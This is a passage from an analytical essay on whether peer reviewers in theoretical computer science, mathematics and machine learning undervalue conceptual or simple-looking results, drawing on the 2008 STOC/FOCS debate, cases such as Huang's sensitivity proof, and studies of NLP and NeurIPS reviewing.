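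Kalai also argued that the best conceptual papers usually have strong technical content. His example was smoothed analysis, a way of explaining why some algorithms work much better in practice than in the worst case. He wrote that Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng's definition was already a nice achievement, but that the difficult theorem that came with it made their paper great.

An anonymous commenter doubted that peer review could identify conceptual contributions. Reviewers can generally agree that a difficult proof contains something non-trivial, the commenter argued, but they probably wouldn't agree on what is conceptually important, and even if they did, they could all be wrong. Rahul Santhanam, who supported the statement, expected more contentious committee meetings because it can take decades to find out whether a contribution was conceptually significant, so early judgements are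 bound to be subjective. He still preferred such judgements to having referees only check that a paper "looks non-trivial".

A commenter who signed as Kirk raised several more objections. Some conceptual papers claim to change how economists or physicists think, but a committee of computer scientists lacks the expertise to judge whether economists will be surprised and can only assess the technical content. Kirk also said that sometimes, after researchers have struggled for years with a hard problem X, somebody replaces it with a similar-sounding problem X′ that avoids the real difficulty and is easy to solve. A reviewer who calls such a result trivial is right. Finally, others may have considered the same model earlier, found everything in it trivial, and decided not to publish. A reviewer could then truthfully answer "yes" to the statement's question but be unable to prove it.

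Mitzenmacher, a Harvard computer scientist, replied that people were exaggerating. He said a conceptual contribution almost always has some technical content, and its authors must still support it with evidence or mathematics. He only wanted committees to be able to accept a paper mainly for its concept. He thought STOC and FOCS had always recognized great concepts but set the bar for them too high, and he generally avoided sending them his papers in which the concept was more interesting than the mathematics. If others did the same, a count of acceptances and rejections would miss part of the problem, because some of these papers would never have been submitted.

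The mathematician Henry Cohn disputed the claim that important contributions usually look obvious afterwards. He gave the example of cryptography, where some of the deepest ideas from the 1980s are very simple. Experts know these ideas aren't obvious, he argued, because they have to teach them carefully to beginners and can generally predict which ones will need the most care. Cohn suspected that when an expert calls a new idea obvious, she usually means that it was "in the air", so it doesn't surprise specialists even though nobody had written it down.

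This is a good argument against step 1, at least for ideas that people have taught for years. But a teacher has seen students get confused, while a reviewer of a new idea has usually not seen anyone try to learn it. Hindsight could also exaggerate how much an idea was already in the air, since an expert who knows the idea can easily reinterpret half-remembered conversations as early versions of it. Cohn accepted the other complaint more readily. He thought too many people in discrete mathematics treated overcoming technical difficulties as a badge of honour, and he would have campaigned solely on the theme that technical simplicity is a virtue.

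### What happened to particular papers

Several people asked for evidence. Salil Vadhan, a signer, conceded that the group had no statistics, only impressions from attending conferences, serving on committees and writing papers. He wasn't sure what would count as convincing evidence, because both the meaning of "conceptual" and the right balance are matters of judgement.

The most famous case to come up was the paper by Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff that introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Committees rejected it several times in the early 1980s before STOC accepted it. Aaronson thought this ironic, since Cohn had chosen cryptography as his example. Cohn guessed that the referees had seen the new concepts but didn't expect them to lead anywhere important, which would be a serious mistake but a different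 one from finding them obvious.

Two people who had read drafts at the time disagreed about what the committees had rejected. Paul Beame, then a graduate student, recalled that the rejected versions had less in them and, in particular, lacked a delicate part of the definition that the accepted version got right. Goldreich replied that the basic concepts had been there from the start, that the definitions had hardly changed, and that there had been "no good reason at all" for three rejections. He remembered another important cryptography paper that a committee rejected once and then accepted after changes mostly to the exposition. Nobody produced a referee's report, so it is unclear whether any reviewer had called zero-knowledge proofs obvious.

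Daniel Golovin offered more direct evidence about simplicity. Some of his papers had received mildly favourable reviews but were narrowly rejected. He improved the results, simplified the proofs and resubmitted the papers to conferences of equal or lower prestige, where the reviews were far less favourable. This resembles an experiment in which reviewers score a harder and an easier version of the same contribution. But the reviewers were different people, he gave no numbers, and when many authors resubmit papers, some will get worse reviews by chance. Authors are also more likely to remember the times when an improved paper was reviewed less favourably.

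Beame's account of committee behaviour is probably more informative, since he had watched several committees. He thought they were very good at accepting papers that introduced new research problems. They did worse with papers that took a completely new approach to a known problem without improving a measure such as running time. He had seen authors and committees "bend over backwards" to find a tiny improvement that would justify accepting such a paper. Those committees evidently appreciated the idea but felt they needed another reason to accept it.

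### What the conferences changed

The STOC 2008 committee had discussed conceptual papers before the statement appeared. According to the proceedings preface (ACM, 2008), its members began a few months before the November 2007 deadline. They agreed that mathematical sophistication, conceptual clarity and extending the reach of theory were all merits, and that an excellent paper could lack any one of them. According to the preface, they made a conscientious effort to treat conceptual innovation and simplicity as strengths.

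The sentence they added to STOC 2008's *Call For Papers* was less direct. It encouraged papers that "broaden the reach of theory" or raise important problems for theorists to study. It didn't mention simplicity, or contributions to problems theorists already knew about, which Beame thought did badly. FOCS 2008 used the same sentence.

In *STOC Business Meeting, Part I*, Lee (2008) wrote that under the new attitude, reviewers who used to write "I like the ideas, but the proofs are simple" would now write "I like the ideas, *and* the proofs are simple!" Lee liked simplicity but defended the older habit, arguing that theorists mostly study idealized problems and so have to decide whether a new idealization teaches them anything. One way to decide is to check whether the old methods still work on it, because if they do, the new model may not be very new.

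In the comments, Lee described an imaginary paper whose result sounds valuable but is easy to prove. A satellite must move through a set of positions and wait at each one for a different length of time while it takes photographs, and the paper gives a fast algorithm that always finds a route within 50% of the best possible total time. The satellite visits every position once, so the total waiting time is the same for every route, and the problem reduces to the familiar one of finding a short tour. The paper's algorithm adds half of each position's waiting time to every link that touches it and then runs a standard algorithm. Mitzenmacher, who had argued the other side, agreed that STOC and FOCS could reject this paper, but he thought the example trivialized the debate because a strong undergraduate would soon find the reduction. The example still shows that "as soon as you define it this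 way, the answer is easy" can be a fair criticism of a paper.

It is hard to tell whether the committee's efforts changed which papers got in. STOC 2008 accepted 80 of 325 submissions, but nobody seems to have published a count that separates conceptual papers from technical ones. Lee reports that the committee accepted 5 of 13 papers on congestion and game theory, and none of 13 on metric embeddings, a technical area about representing distances. The list *Papers accepted to STOC 2008* includes Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan's "Universal Semantic Communication I", which is about whether two intelligent beings can communicate without any common language. Kirk had named it as a conceptual paper that he wouldn't strongly support. The new policy may have helped it, or the committee might have accepted it anyway.

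### Scarce places and risky papers

Another possible explanation for the complaint is that STOC became more selective. By ACM's count, it accepted 75 of 211 papers in 1997 (36%) and 80 of 325 in 2008 (25%), the lowest rate of any year that ACM lists. A commenter named Piotr argued that the falling acceptance rate was the root of the problem, because people with shrinking resources tend to avoid gambles. In his argument, a paper that introduces a new model is a gamble, since most new models lead nowhere and a few become classics, while a committee can immediately see the value of a paper that solves a known open problem. A 2008 post on the blog Computational Complexity made a similar point, that strong technical papers are easier to recognize than strong conceptual ones.

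If Piotr was right, conceptual papers should have done better once the programme had more room. Aaronson favoured increasing it from about 80 papers to 100 or 120. Vadhan opposed this because people would hear fewer talks outside their own speciality. STOC did grow somewhat, accepting 100 papers in 2013, but submissions grew too, and the acceptance rate stayed between 27% and 29% in the years after 2008 for which ACM lists figures. These figures aren't broken down by type of paper, so they can't be used to test Piotr's explanation.

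Mikkel Thorup, an algorithms researcher, argued that new models should get only a limited share of conference places. If a field wants an average of $d$ papers on each problem, only a fraction $1/d$ of its papers can introduce new problems. He preferred $d$ to be greater than 2, which would leave fewer than 40 of STOC's 80 places for new problems. He also thought it was the author's job to convince the committee. He pointed out that Alan Turing proposed a simple model of computation and also argued at length that it captured everything a person could compute by following rules. Thorup wrote that a committee could have been justified in rejecting Turing's paper if it had lacked that argument.

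### Goldreich's grades

A year later, Goldreich (2009) again complained, in *What's wrong with STOC/FOCS?*, that almost all the reviews he had seen in recent years ignored a paper's conceptual message and concentrated on the novelty and difficulty of its technical development. He argued that as acceptance at STOC or FOCS came to matter more for people's careers, competition led committees to rely on difficulty because it was easiest to assess and defend in discussion. He admitted that he couldn't prove this with hard facts.

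He described the supposed bias using his own grading scale. By his account, papers that he scored 6 or 7 for technical difficulty and 3 or 4 for their conceptual message were often accepted, while papers that he scored 7 for their message and 4 for difficulty rarely were.

It takes surprisingly little bias to produce this pattern. Suppose a committee gives difficulty a weight of $w$ and the conceptual message a weight of $1-w$. Using the midpoints of his ranges, the hard paper has grades of 6.5 and 3.5, and the conceptual paper has grades of 4 and 7. The committee prefers the hard paper if

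$$6.5w + 3.5(1-w) > 4w + 7(1-w)$$

which holds whenever $w$ is above about 0.58. A committee that counted difficulty only one and a half times as much as the message would therefore choose as Goldreich describes.

Even a committee that gave difficulty and conceptual value equal weight might prefer the hard paper if it could grade difficulty accurately but conceptual value only roughly. When grades are unreliable, a very high one is partly luck, so the committee should expect the paper's true value to be closer to average. If a fraction $r$ of the variation in conceptual grades reflects real differences between papers, the conceptual paper's expected advantage shrinks from 3.5 points to $3.5r$. The hard paper's advantage in difficulty is 2.5 points, so the committee should prefer it whenever $r$ is below about 0.71. If reviewers disagree about conceptual merit as much as the anonymous commenter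 expected, $r$ could easily be lower.

A committee like this would treat conceptual papers fairly on average, but it would give the weak ones too much credit and the best ones too little. Researchers who wrote the best ones would have good reason to complain, though hindsight would not be the cause. Telling reviewers to respect conceptual work wouldn't fix the problem unless they also became better at recognizing which conceptual work was good.

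In a 2009 comment that Goldreich reproduced, Vadhan suggested that reviewers ask how much the field learns from a paper. He thought a paper's difficulty had no bearing on its value, even though people may learn a lot from a difficult one. This standard would help a simple paper with an important message, but reviewers would still have to predict what others will learn.

### New conferences for concepts and simplicity

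Goldreich and others founded a new conference, Innovations in Computer Science, to give more weight to the conceptual message of papers. Luca Trevisan, who had served on the STOC 2008 committee, worried that it would create an imbalance instead of correcting one, and would penalize "necessary, hard, and unglamorous technical work". Goldreich saw no danger of that in the near future. After the first meeting in January 2010, he thought the programme looked very good and somewhat more conceptual, but the conference had not met his hopes because competitive attitudes hadn't changed. He described his group's success in influencing STOC and FOCS as "very limited (to say the least)", and soon afterwards tentatively decided to stop submitting to them except with co-authors who needed the promotion.

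The conference is now called Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science (ITCS), and it still asks for papers with a strong conceptual message. The Symposium on Simplicity in Algorithms, which began in 2018, addresses the other complaint by welcoming simpler algorithms and simpler proofs of known results. Enough researchers evidently wanted such venues to keep them going. But publishing there may not earn authors as much credit as publishing at STOC or FOCS. Goldreich believed that papers rejected by those two conferences and published elsewhere had less influence, or took longer to have it.

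One commenter on Lee's report gave an example of a paper that succeeded without appearing at either conference. In 1999, Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou, who later signed the statement, asked how much worse a system such as a network performs when every user acts selfishly. The commenter thought the paper wasn't very interesting technically. It appeared at a less prestigious conference, but it opened a line of research on what people now call the price of anarchy. By 2008, papers on congestion and game theory were doing better than average at STOC. The idea eventually got credit, but the example doesn't show whether ideas of similar merit went unnoticed.

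### Two short results that won credit at once

Simple results can also win immediate admiration. In 2019 the mathematician Hao Huang proved the sensitivity conjecture in about two pages, after theoretical computer scientists had been trying to prove it for almost thirty years. The conjecture concerns functions that take a string of $n$ bits and return yes or no. For a given input, some bits would change the answer if flipped alone, and a function's sensitivity is the largest number of such bits that any input has. Researchers knew that many other measures of a function's complexity were closely related to one another, but couldn't show that sensitivity was related to them too.

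In 1992 Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial had translated the conjecture into a question about cubes. Take the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube and choose more than half of them. Must some chosen corner have many chosen neighbours? Huang proved that at least one has $\sqrt{n}$ or more. He used a table of numbers built up one dimension at a time:

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_n=\begin{pmatrix}A_{n-1}&I\\I&-A_{n-1}\end{pmatrix}$$

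Without the minus signs, $A_n$ would just record which corners are neighbours. With them, multiplying $A_n$ by itself gives $n$ times the identity matrix, so every eigenvalue is $\sqrt{n}$ or $-\sqrt{n}$. The diagonal entries add up to zero, so the two values occur equally often. A standard theorem then implies that if you keep only the rows and columns of the chosen corners, the largest eigenvalue is still at least $\sqrt{n}$. This eigenvalue is at most the largest number of chosen neighbours that any chosen corner has, which finishes the proof.

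A graduate student can check every step of the proof, which uses only material that was in textbooks in 1992. Experts still celebrated it within days, and nobody could plausibly claim that anyone could have done it, because so many specialists had tried and failed. As with the sewing machine in patent law, their failures showed how hard the idea was to find. Gotsman and Linial's contribution was more conceptual, and its full value was much harder to see in 1992, when nobody knew whether the cube question would be easier than the original.

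The Jacobian conjecture is a more extreme case. It concerned polynomial maps, which take $n$ complex numbers to $n$ others using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that any such map that is reversible near every point is reversible as a whole. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) recount in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions on 20 July 2026. By their account, Akhil Mathew had prompted the question, and the map came from work by the AI system Claude Fable. Computer-checked verifications appeared the same day. Experts considered the result a milestone, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

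The counterexample is a map that can be written in three lines. One can check by hand that it sends three different points, including $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, to the same place, so it can't be reversible, and a short calculation confirms that it meets the conjecture's condition. Terence Tao remarked in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the counterexample looks like "a massive miracle". Three polynomials of degree seven, like those in the map, have a total of 360 adjustable coefficients, which would have to satisfy 1,329 equations at once.

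Tao's post explains where the map comes from. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so there are three ways to undo the multiplication. But if you change the linear and quadratic polynomials only slightly, you can still tell which factor was which. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally, as a counterexample must be. The remaining work is to reduce the problem to three dimensions without losing this property. Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why one step of this reduction works.

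After reading this, the counterexample seems much less miraculous, and a reader might wonder why nobody had thought of it. But the result could win credit before most people had seen any explanation, because the question was famous and anyone could check the answer. Many people had failed to settle it, and Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture* has a discussion of a 2004 proof of the two-dimensional case that an expert had vouched for but that turned out to be flawed. These failures are a slightly misleading measure of difficulty, because many of those people were trying to prove the conjecture, which was impossible in three or more dimensions. Far fewer may have seriously looked for a counterexample of this kind.

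When a clarification introduces the question it answers, there is no record of earlier failed attempts to answer that question. Readers also can't check the clarification the way they can check that three points coincide.

### Should credit move from proof to explanation?

When referees check a mathematical paper for errors, obvious steps can count in its favour because they make the proof easier to trust. Christian Geist, Benedikt Löwe and Bart Van Kerkhove, in *Peer Review and Knowledge by Testimony in Mathematics* (2010), reported that journal editors don't all expect referees to check every proof in full. Line Edslev Andersen's interviews with mathematicians, in *Acceptable Gaps in Mathematical Proofs* (2020), suggest that referees pay less attention to steps they consider routine. Neither study set out to measure how an obvious-looking main idea affects a paper's score.

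Some mathematicians have long thought that their profession rewards the wrong thing. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston argued, partly from experience, that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics. Early in his career he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and other mathematicians left the area because they thought he was finishing it. He concluded that they had wanted understanding more than answers, and later put much more effort into helping others think about his work.

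David Bessis describes mathematicians' usual values more bluntly in *The fall of the theorem economy*. He writes that "definitions are worth zero points", exposition counts against you, and the best jobs go to the people who proved the hardest theorems. His example is a preprint of his own whose main innovation was two definitions, which made the theorem easy. The preprint has dozens of citations, and its language appears in a 700-page book, but his standing rose because of a different paper, which used one of the definitions to solve a classical problem. The example suggests that he expected little reward for finishing the preprint. He never submitted it, so the example doesn't show that referees undervalue definitions.

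Bessis also says the system worked because solving a big conjecture was like a cryptographic proof that you had come up with a genuinely new concept. Good concepts are hard to recognize, but one that helps solve a problem others have failed to solve is probably good. A fair reviewer who cared only about concepts might therefore still give theorems most of the credit. Lee looks at technical depth for a similar reason.

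AI has weakened this signal, because a machine can now solve a hard problem without giving anyone a useful new concept. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, argues that problem solving was always a proxy for deeper goals, one that was largely accurate while proofs were scarce but has become misaligned now that they are abundant. Tao's essay for the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), calls theory building at least as significant as problem solving and quotes Thurston's remark that mathematicians aren't trying to meet an "abstract production quota". After OpenAI released more than 700 papers, Calegari (2026) wrote in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* that some contained tremendous ideas but that they were "atrociously written". He thinks mathematicians should focus on how they hire, publish and train students, because they control those things.

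Cohn, who had doubted the 2008 statement, describes a related problem in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). He writes that the community gives less credit for following up or polishing a discovery, even to somebody who understands it better than its discoverer did. He expects these norms to change, perhaps quickly. This is largely consistent with his position in 2008, when he denied that experts dismissed important new ideas as obvious but complained that people undervalued simplicity. Polishing somebody else's discovery is a different kind of work from coming up with a new idea.

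Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, offers the most concrete proposal. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), he wants mathematicians to give new "motivated explanations" credit similar to what they have given proofs of open problems. A motivated explanation introduces definitions in the middle, after establishing the problem they solve, rather than at the start as a proof does. It may also begin with a wrong idea and correct it. Sanderson notes that Timothy Gowers spent about half of his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a collection of such explanations, and that Gowers thought winning the Fields Medal had made him freer to do this work.

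Sanderson's test of a good explanation is that it should feel "like you could have discovered it yourself", so an author succeeds by making the idea seem as obvious as possible in hindsight. If reviewers hold that impression against a paper, they will penalize the best explanations most and give authors a reason to explain badly. Sanderson admits that nobody can verify an explanation as a computer verifies a proof, but thinks that asking whether it is clear where each new idea came from gives a nearly yes-or-no answer. A reviewer can use that question to judge how well the author has explained an idea, but not how much anybody needed the explanation.

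In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes subtracting everything in a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce and giving credit for what remains, such as choosing the problem, reformulating it decisively or creating a concept. Boaz Barak, who had opposed general rules in the 2008 discussion, is less worried about the existing system. In *Math after AI* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory, he says that solving an open problem is the easiest way to verify that somebody has done something new and interesting, but not necessarily the most important contribution. He thinks universities evaluate researchers inefficiently enough that other kinds of work can flourish anyway, and points out that people remember Euclid more for organizing known results than for discovering new ones.

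In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász is suspicious that people have begun to say problems were just proxies for theories only now that AI has surpassed humans at solving some of them. He writes that most mathematicians had seemed to value problem solving highly, as their prizes and top journals showed, and that many saw theory building as a means to an end. This fairly describes what the profession rewarded, but some mathematicians had been arguing for decades that problems were proxies for theories, as Thurston's essay shows. Juhász also warns that AI may soon be good at building theories. Under Guo's rule, human authors would then lose credit for any definition that a standard tool could have produced, however much confusion the definition removed.

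## What machine-learning reviewers do with unsurprising results

The theorists who argued in 2008 about whether committees undervalued simple ideas had only their impressions as evidence. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of machine learning that deals with human language, have a little more. The main NLP conferences now tell reviewers that "the results are not surprising" is a poor reason to reject a paper, and authors can report reviewers who use it anyway. One team has also labelled hundreds of passages from real reviews. Most NLP papers report experiments, so this evidence bears more on step 3, whether reviewers mark work down for seeming obvious, than on conceptual work in particular.

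### From a list of shortcuts to a rule

Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, argued that large conferences set their reviewers an impossible task. A reviewer may have to compare a paper with an incomplete evaluation to one that applies only to a narrow problem, when neither is objectively better. So reviewers fall back on shortcuts and mark papers down for clumsy English, for failing to beat the best published system, for studying a language other than English, or for contributing a dataset instead of a model.

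This list included "too simple". Rogers and Augenstein explained that a typical accepted paper had a sophisticated model in it, so a simple solution could look as though its authors hadn't done enough work. That mistake differs from hindsight obviousness, because a reviewer could make it even if she were sure that she would never have thought of the idea. The 2020 list didn't include "not surprising", and it came from experience and earlier literature rather than from a count of reviews.

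The same paper contains some evidence against the complaint about conceptual work. Rogers and Augenstein say their anonymous reviewers were disappointed to find nothing new in it. They accept this, and reply that NLP lacks implementation of reforms, not conceptual innovation, and that "as researchers, we tend to only value the latter". If they are right, NLP reviewers give new ideas too much credit compared with useful work that isn't new. But they probably meant new ideas of any kind, and a clarification that looks obvious might not count as new.

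Rogers and Augenstein later wrote reviewer guidance for ACL Rolling Review (ARR), the shared system that now reviews most papers for the main NLP conferences. A 2020 conference had warned reviewers about eight shortcuts. ARR's list of shortcuts had 14 by 2022, including "not surprising", and now has 16. The current entry on unsurprising results begins "Many findings seem obvious in retrospect", and adds that the community may still be unaware of them and unable to build on them. ARR has since added that some findings seem intuitive but "haven't previously been tested empirically". According to the entry on simple methods, a method should be judged by whether it works, not by how complicated it is, and simpler solutions are "in fact preferable" because they break less easily and are easier to deploy.

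Only the part about building blocks applies well to a clarification. Nobody tests a definition empirically or deploys it, so a reviewer could follow the added sentence and still dismiss the distinction between inner and outer alignment as something everybody knew. ARR's list of faults includes key terms that are vague or undefined. Reviewers are therefore supposed to penalize a paper for lacking good definitions, but neither list includes an instruction to reward a paper whose main product is a good definition.

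To prevent hindsight bias, ARR also asks reviewers to skim a paper and decide whether an answer to its question would advance the field before they look at the results. This is close to what Mandel proposed for patent juries, and more promising than a warning alone, which Fischhoff reports has no discernible effect. But reviewers don't have to write down their first judgement, and most abstracts reveal the results. Reviewers of a conceptual paper may be unable to follow the instruction, since the question often makes sense only once they understand the distinction that answers it.

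### How a reviewer can still act on the feeling

Since October 2024, authors have been able to report a review that relies on one of the listed shortcuts. According to ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024), the area chair, who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers, should look for blanket statements such as "not novel" without references and ask the reviewer to fix them. ARR can bar reviewers from the next round of submissions, but only in egregious cases, such as extremely terse or unprofessional reviews.

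These rules restrict what reviewers write, but a reviewer who finds a paper obvious can still give it a low score. ARR asks for separate scores for soundness and excitement, as well as an overall recommendation. Reviewers must justify a low soundness score in the text, but not a low excitement score, because excitement is a matter of personal taste. A reviewer bored by an idea that now seems obvious can therefore score it low on excitement without calling it obvious, and nobody can report her for it. Area chairs can still recommend a paper that didn't excite its reviewers, but ARR includes "surprising" among the qualities they should look for when nominating papers for awards.

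When the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced separate scores for soundness and excitement at its 2023 conference, its programme chairs wanted every sound paper to appear somewhere, and excitement to decide which ones got the limited places in the main programme. Under that system, a sound paper that seemed obvious in hindsight would lose prestige but still be published.

### What LazyReview counted

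In *LAZYREVIEW*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how the shortcuts appear in 684 ARR reviews of 476 papers, all written before people commonly used chatbots for reviewing. GPT-4 searched each review's "summary of weaknesses" for passages that might match something on ARR's list and picked out 1,776, mostly a single sentence long. Two doctoral students then labelled 500 of them by type of shortcut, and a more senior researcher settled their disagreements.

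Three people checked GPT-4's selection by judging 100 of the passages it had picked, and about 74% were real candidates. The number of dismissive sentences GPT-4 missed is unknown, because the check included only passages it had picked. For the same reason, the paper's reported recall of 1.00 doesn't show that GPT-4 found them all.

The students often disagreed about the labels. Purkayastha and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. With ARR's 2022 wording, kappa was 0.31. Longer descriptions raised it to 0.38 on the same 50 passages, and worked examples brought it to 0.52 on 50 new ones. A second group of students, who hadn't helped write the instructions, got 0.32, 0.36 and 0.48. The instructions probably improved, although the last 50 passages may have been easier. The original students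 mostly agreed on which passages were unproblematic but had trouble saying which shortcut a problematic one contained.

The examples given to annotators show why. The one for "not surprising" comes from a reviewer who complained of a lack of technical novelty and said a strategy for selecting data was barely better than random selection. The reviewer didn't say in either remark that the result was predictable. The example for "too simple" comes from a reviewer who thought a proposed method amounted to adjusting one setting and doubted that this was enough for a long paper. That criticism may well have been fair.

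The most frequent shortcut was asking for extra experiments without a good reason, followed by "not novel" and complaints about the English. Purkayastha and colleagues give no counts for "not surprising" or "too simple", so we know only that each was rarer than "not novel". The scale on their chart of the labels runs to 80. If the scale counts passages, each of the two probably makes up no more than about 16% of the 500.

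Even exact counts wouldn't give a rate of unfair rejection. The 500 passages are a sample of suspicious sentences, not of reviews or decisions, and the study didn't check whether a passage lowered a score or led to a rejection. One quoted reviewer called an approach "rather incremental" under weaknesses, then added that this probably wasn't a weakness, just that the paper wasn't an eye-opener. That sentence counts as lazy thinking whether or not it hurt the paper's chances. The label also doesn't mean the criticism was wrong, since ARR says such comments may point to legitimate problems.

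The count could also be too low. A reviewer who finds an idea obvious may ask for more experiments instead of saying so, and her request would be counted in the largest category. This is only a guess, but it fits Beame's account of committees that wanted a small technical improvement before accepting an idea they liked. We also can't tell from LazyReview whether reviewers call conceptual papers unsurprising more often than other papers, because it doesn't separate the two.

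### Does the guidance improve reviews?

Purkayastha and colleagues also ran an experiment on 50 of the reviews. Two doctoral students rewrote them to follow ARR's guidelines, and two others did the same but could also see which passages had been labelled as shortcuts. Judges compared the versions in pairs. They found the rewrites made with the labels better justified than the original reviews in 85% of comparisons, and better justified than the rewrites made with the guidelines alone in 70%.

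The effect of the guidelines on their own matters more here, because reviewers don't normally get labels. For how well each version followed the guidelines, the study reports fitted strengths of 1.6 for rewrites with labels, 0.4 for rewrites with guidelines alone and −1.5 for the originals. In the model used, a version with strength $a$ beats one with strength $b$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

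so the guidelines alone should beat the original reviews about 87% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, since people told to make a review follow some guidelines will usually manage it. Those who had only the guidelines often moved a criticism from the weaknesses to the comments instead of rethinking it. And nobody in the experiment gave a paper a new score. It supports the view that guidance makes reviews more useful to authors, but an author whose paper looks obvious mainly wants to know whether the score would change.

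Many reviewers may not read the guidance anyway. In a survey after the 2023 conference, 13.4% of the reviewers who answered said they would probably never have time for training in any format, and keener reviewers were presumably more likely to answer. The workload has since grown. ACL Rolling Review (2026) describes a "reviewing crisis", with about 17,000 submissions in May 2026.

### What authors complained about

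The best figures on how often authors object to reviews come from *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023). The conference let authors flag a review for any of ten problems, and they flagged 12.9% of all reviews. The most common category of complaint, used for 678 reviews (5.4%), covered shortcuts such as "not novel", "not surprising", "too simple" and "not SOTA" (meaning that the results don't beat the state of the art). The next most common complaint was that the reviewer lacked expertise, at 4.3%.

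Purkayastha and colleagues cite the same report for a figure of 24.3%, which is the shortcuts' share of all complaints. Complaints about shortcuts amount to 5.4% of reviews. Since 4,069 papers had been reviewed, at most one paper in six received a review that the paper's authors flagged for any of these reasons. "Not surprising" and "too simple" must account for only some of those cases.

The true rate could be higher, since some authors may have withdrawn their papers without complaining. It could also be lower, since others had an obvious motive to complain about a fair review, and comments from the area chairs suggest that many of the flags weren't fully justified. If 5.4% is roughly right, most NLP papers don't draw this objection in a form that their authors consider worth reporting. But the figure covers all kinds of papers at the conference, and the objection could still be common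 among the few that mainly offer a new distinction.

### How much of a decision is noise

Authors whose work is undervalued usually learn this from a rejection, but two experiments at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, show that a single rejection reveals little. In 2014 and 2021, the organizers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the 2014 committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%.

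The committees mostly agreed about which papers to reject. In 2021, one committee accepted 14.9% of the papers the other rejected, and rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted. If both had picked papers at random, the second figure would have been about 77%.

Some of these disagreements were mild. When Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded decisions that an area chair had marked as borderline, the disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16%. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as closely related earlier work. Whether a paper counts as novel therefore depends partly on who reviews it.

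In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public scores from another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), to estimate that two committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of its papers. The estimates showed no clear trend from 2017 to 2025. They may be slightly low, because the same method gave 21.9% for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, where the true figure, excluding withdrawn papers, was 26.6%.

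A single rejection is weak evidence that a committee undervalues conceptual papers. Suppose an unbiased committee would accept a conceptual paper 50% of the time, and a biased one 40% of the time. The biased committee is then only 1.2 times as likely to reject it (60% against 50%). An author who initially thought bias 50% likely should raise that to about 55% after one rejection, and to 63% after three in a row. To have an 80% chance of detecting the bias statistically, she would need the results for nearly 400 such papers and as many equally good papers of other kinds.

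This noise averages out over many papers, so it isn't a bias. But like inconsistent patent decisions, it gives many people reason to complain, and people find it more satisfying to blame a rejection on reviewers who thought the result was obvious than on bad luck.

### What the NeurIPS experiments could not detect

Agreement between committees doesn't show that they were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly. Two committees that both undervalued clarifications would also agree to reject them, and this would count as consistency in the experiment.

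The same problem affects their estimate of how subjective the scores were. They split the score that reviewer $j$ gave to paper $i$ into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the part of the score that all reviewers of a paper share, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is her particular opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. So after correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share.

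Cortes and Lawrence call $f_i$ objective quality, but it would include any prejudice that all reviewers shared. If every reviewer took a point off for obviousness, obvious-looking papers would appear objectively worse. If only some reviewers did, the effect would appear in $\epsilon_{ij}$ as a difference of opinion. The model can't distinguish either effect from accurate judgement.

Among the 414 papers accepted in 2014, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citation counts seven years later (0.05, standard error 0.05). Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a flawed measure of worth, and this analysis didn't separate conceptual papers from others, but it gives some reason to doubt that reviewers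 can tell an important clarification from a merely sound one.

At NeurIPS in 2021, a paper could officially lose marks for being obvious, because the lowest of the ten scores on the review form was "Trivial or wrong". Scores that low may be too rare to matter much. At ICLR the same year, by Huang's count, reviewers gave the lowest score in only 14 of 11,488 reviews.

### Papers that argue instead of experimenting

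Rogers and Augenstein's main remedy in 2020 was to stop making different kinds of papers compete. They wanted surveys, opinion pieces and datasets each to have their own acceptance quota and review form. Machine-learning conferences have partly moved in this direction. The International Conference on Machine Learning opened a separate track in 2024 for position papers, which argue for a point of view and don't have to report new experiments, and NeurIPS did the same in 2025.

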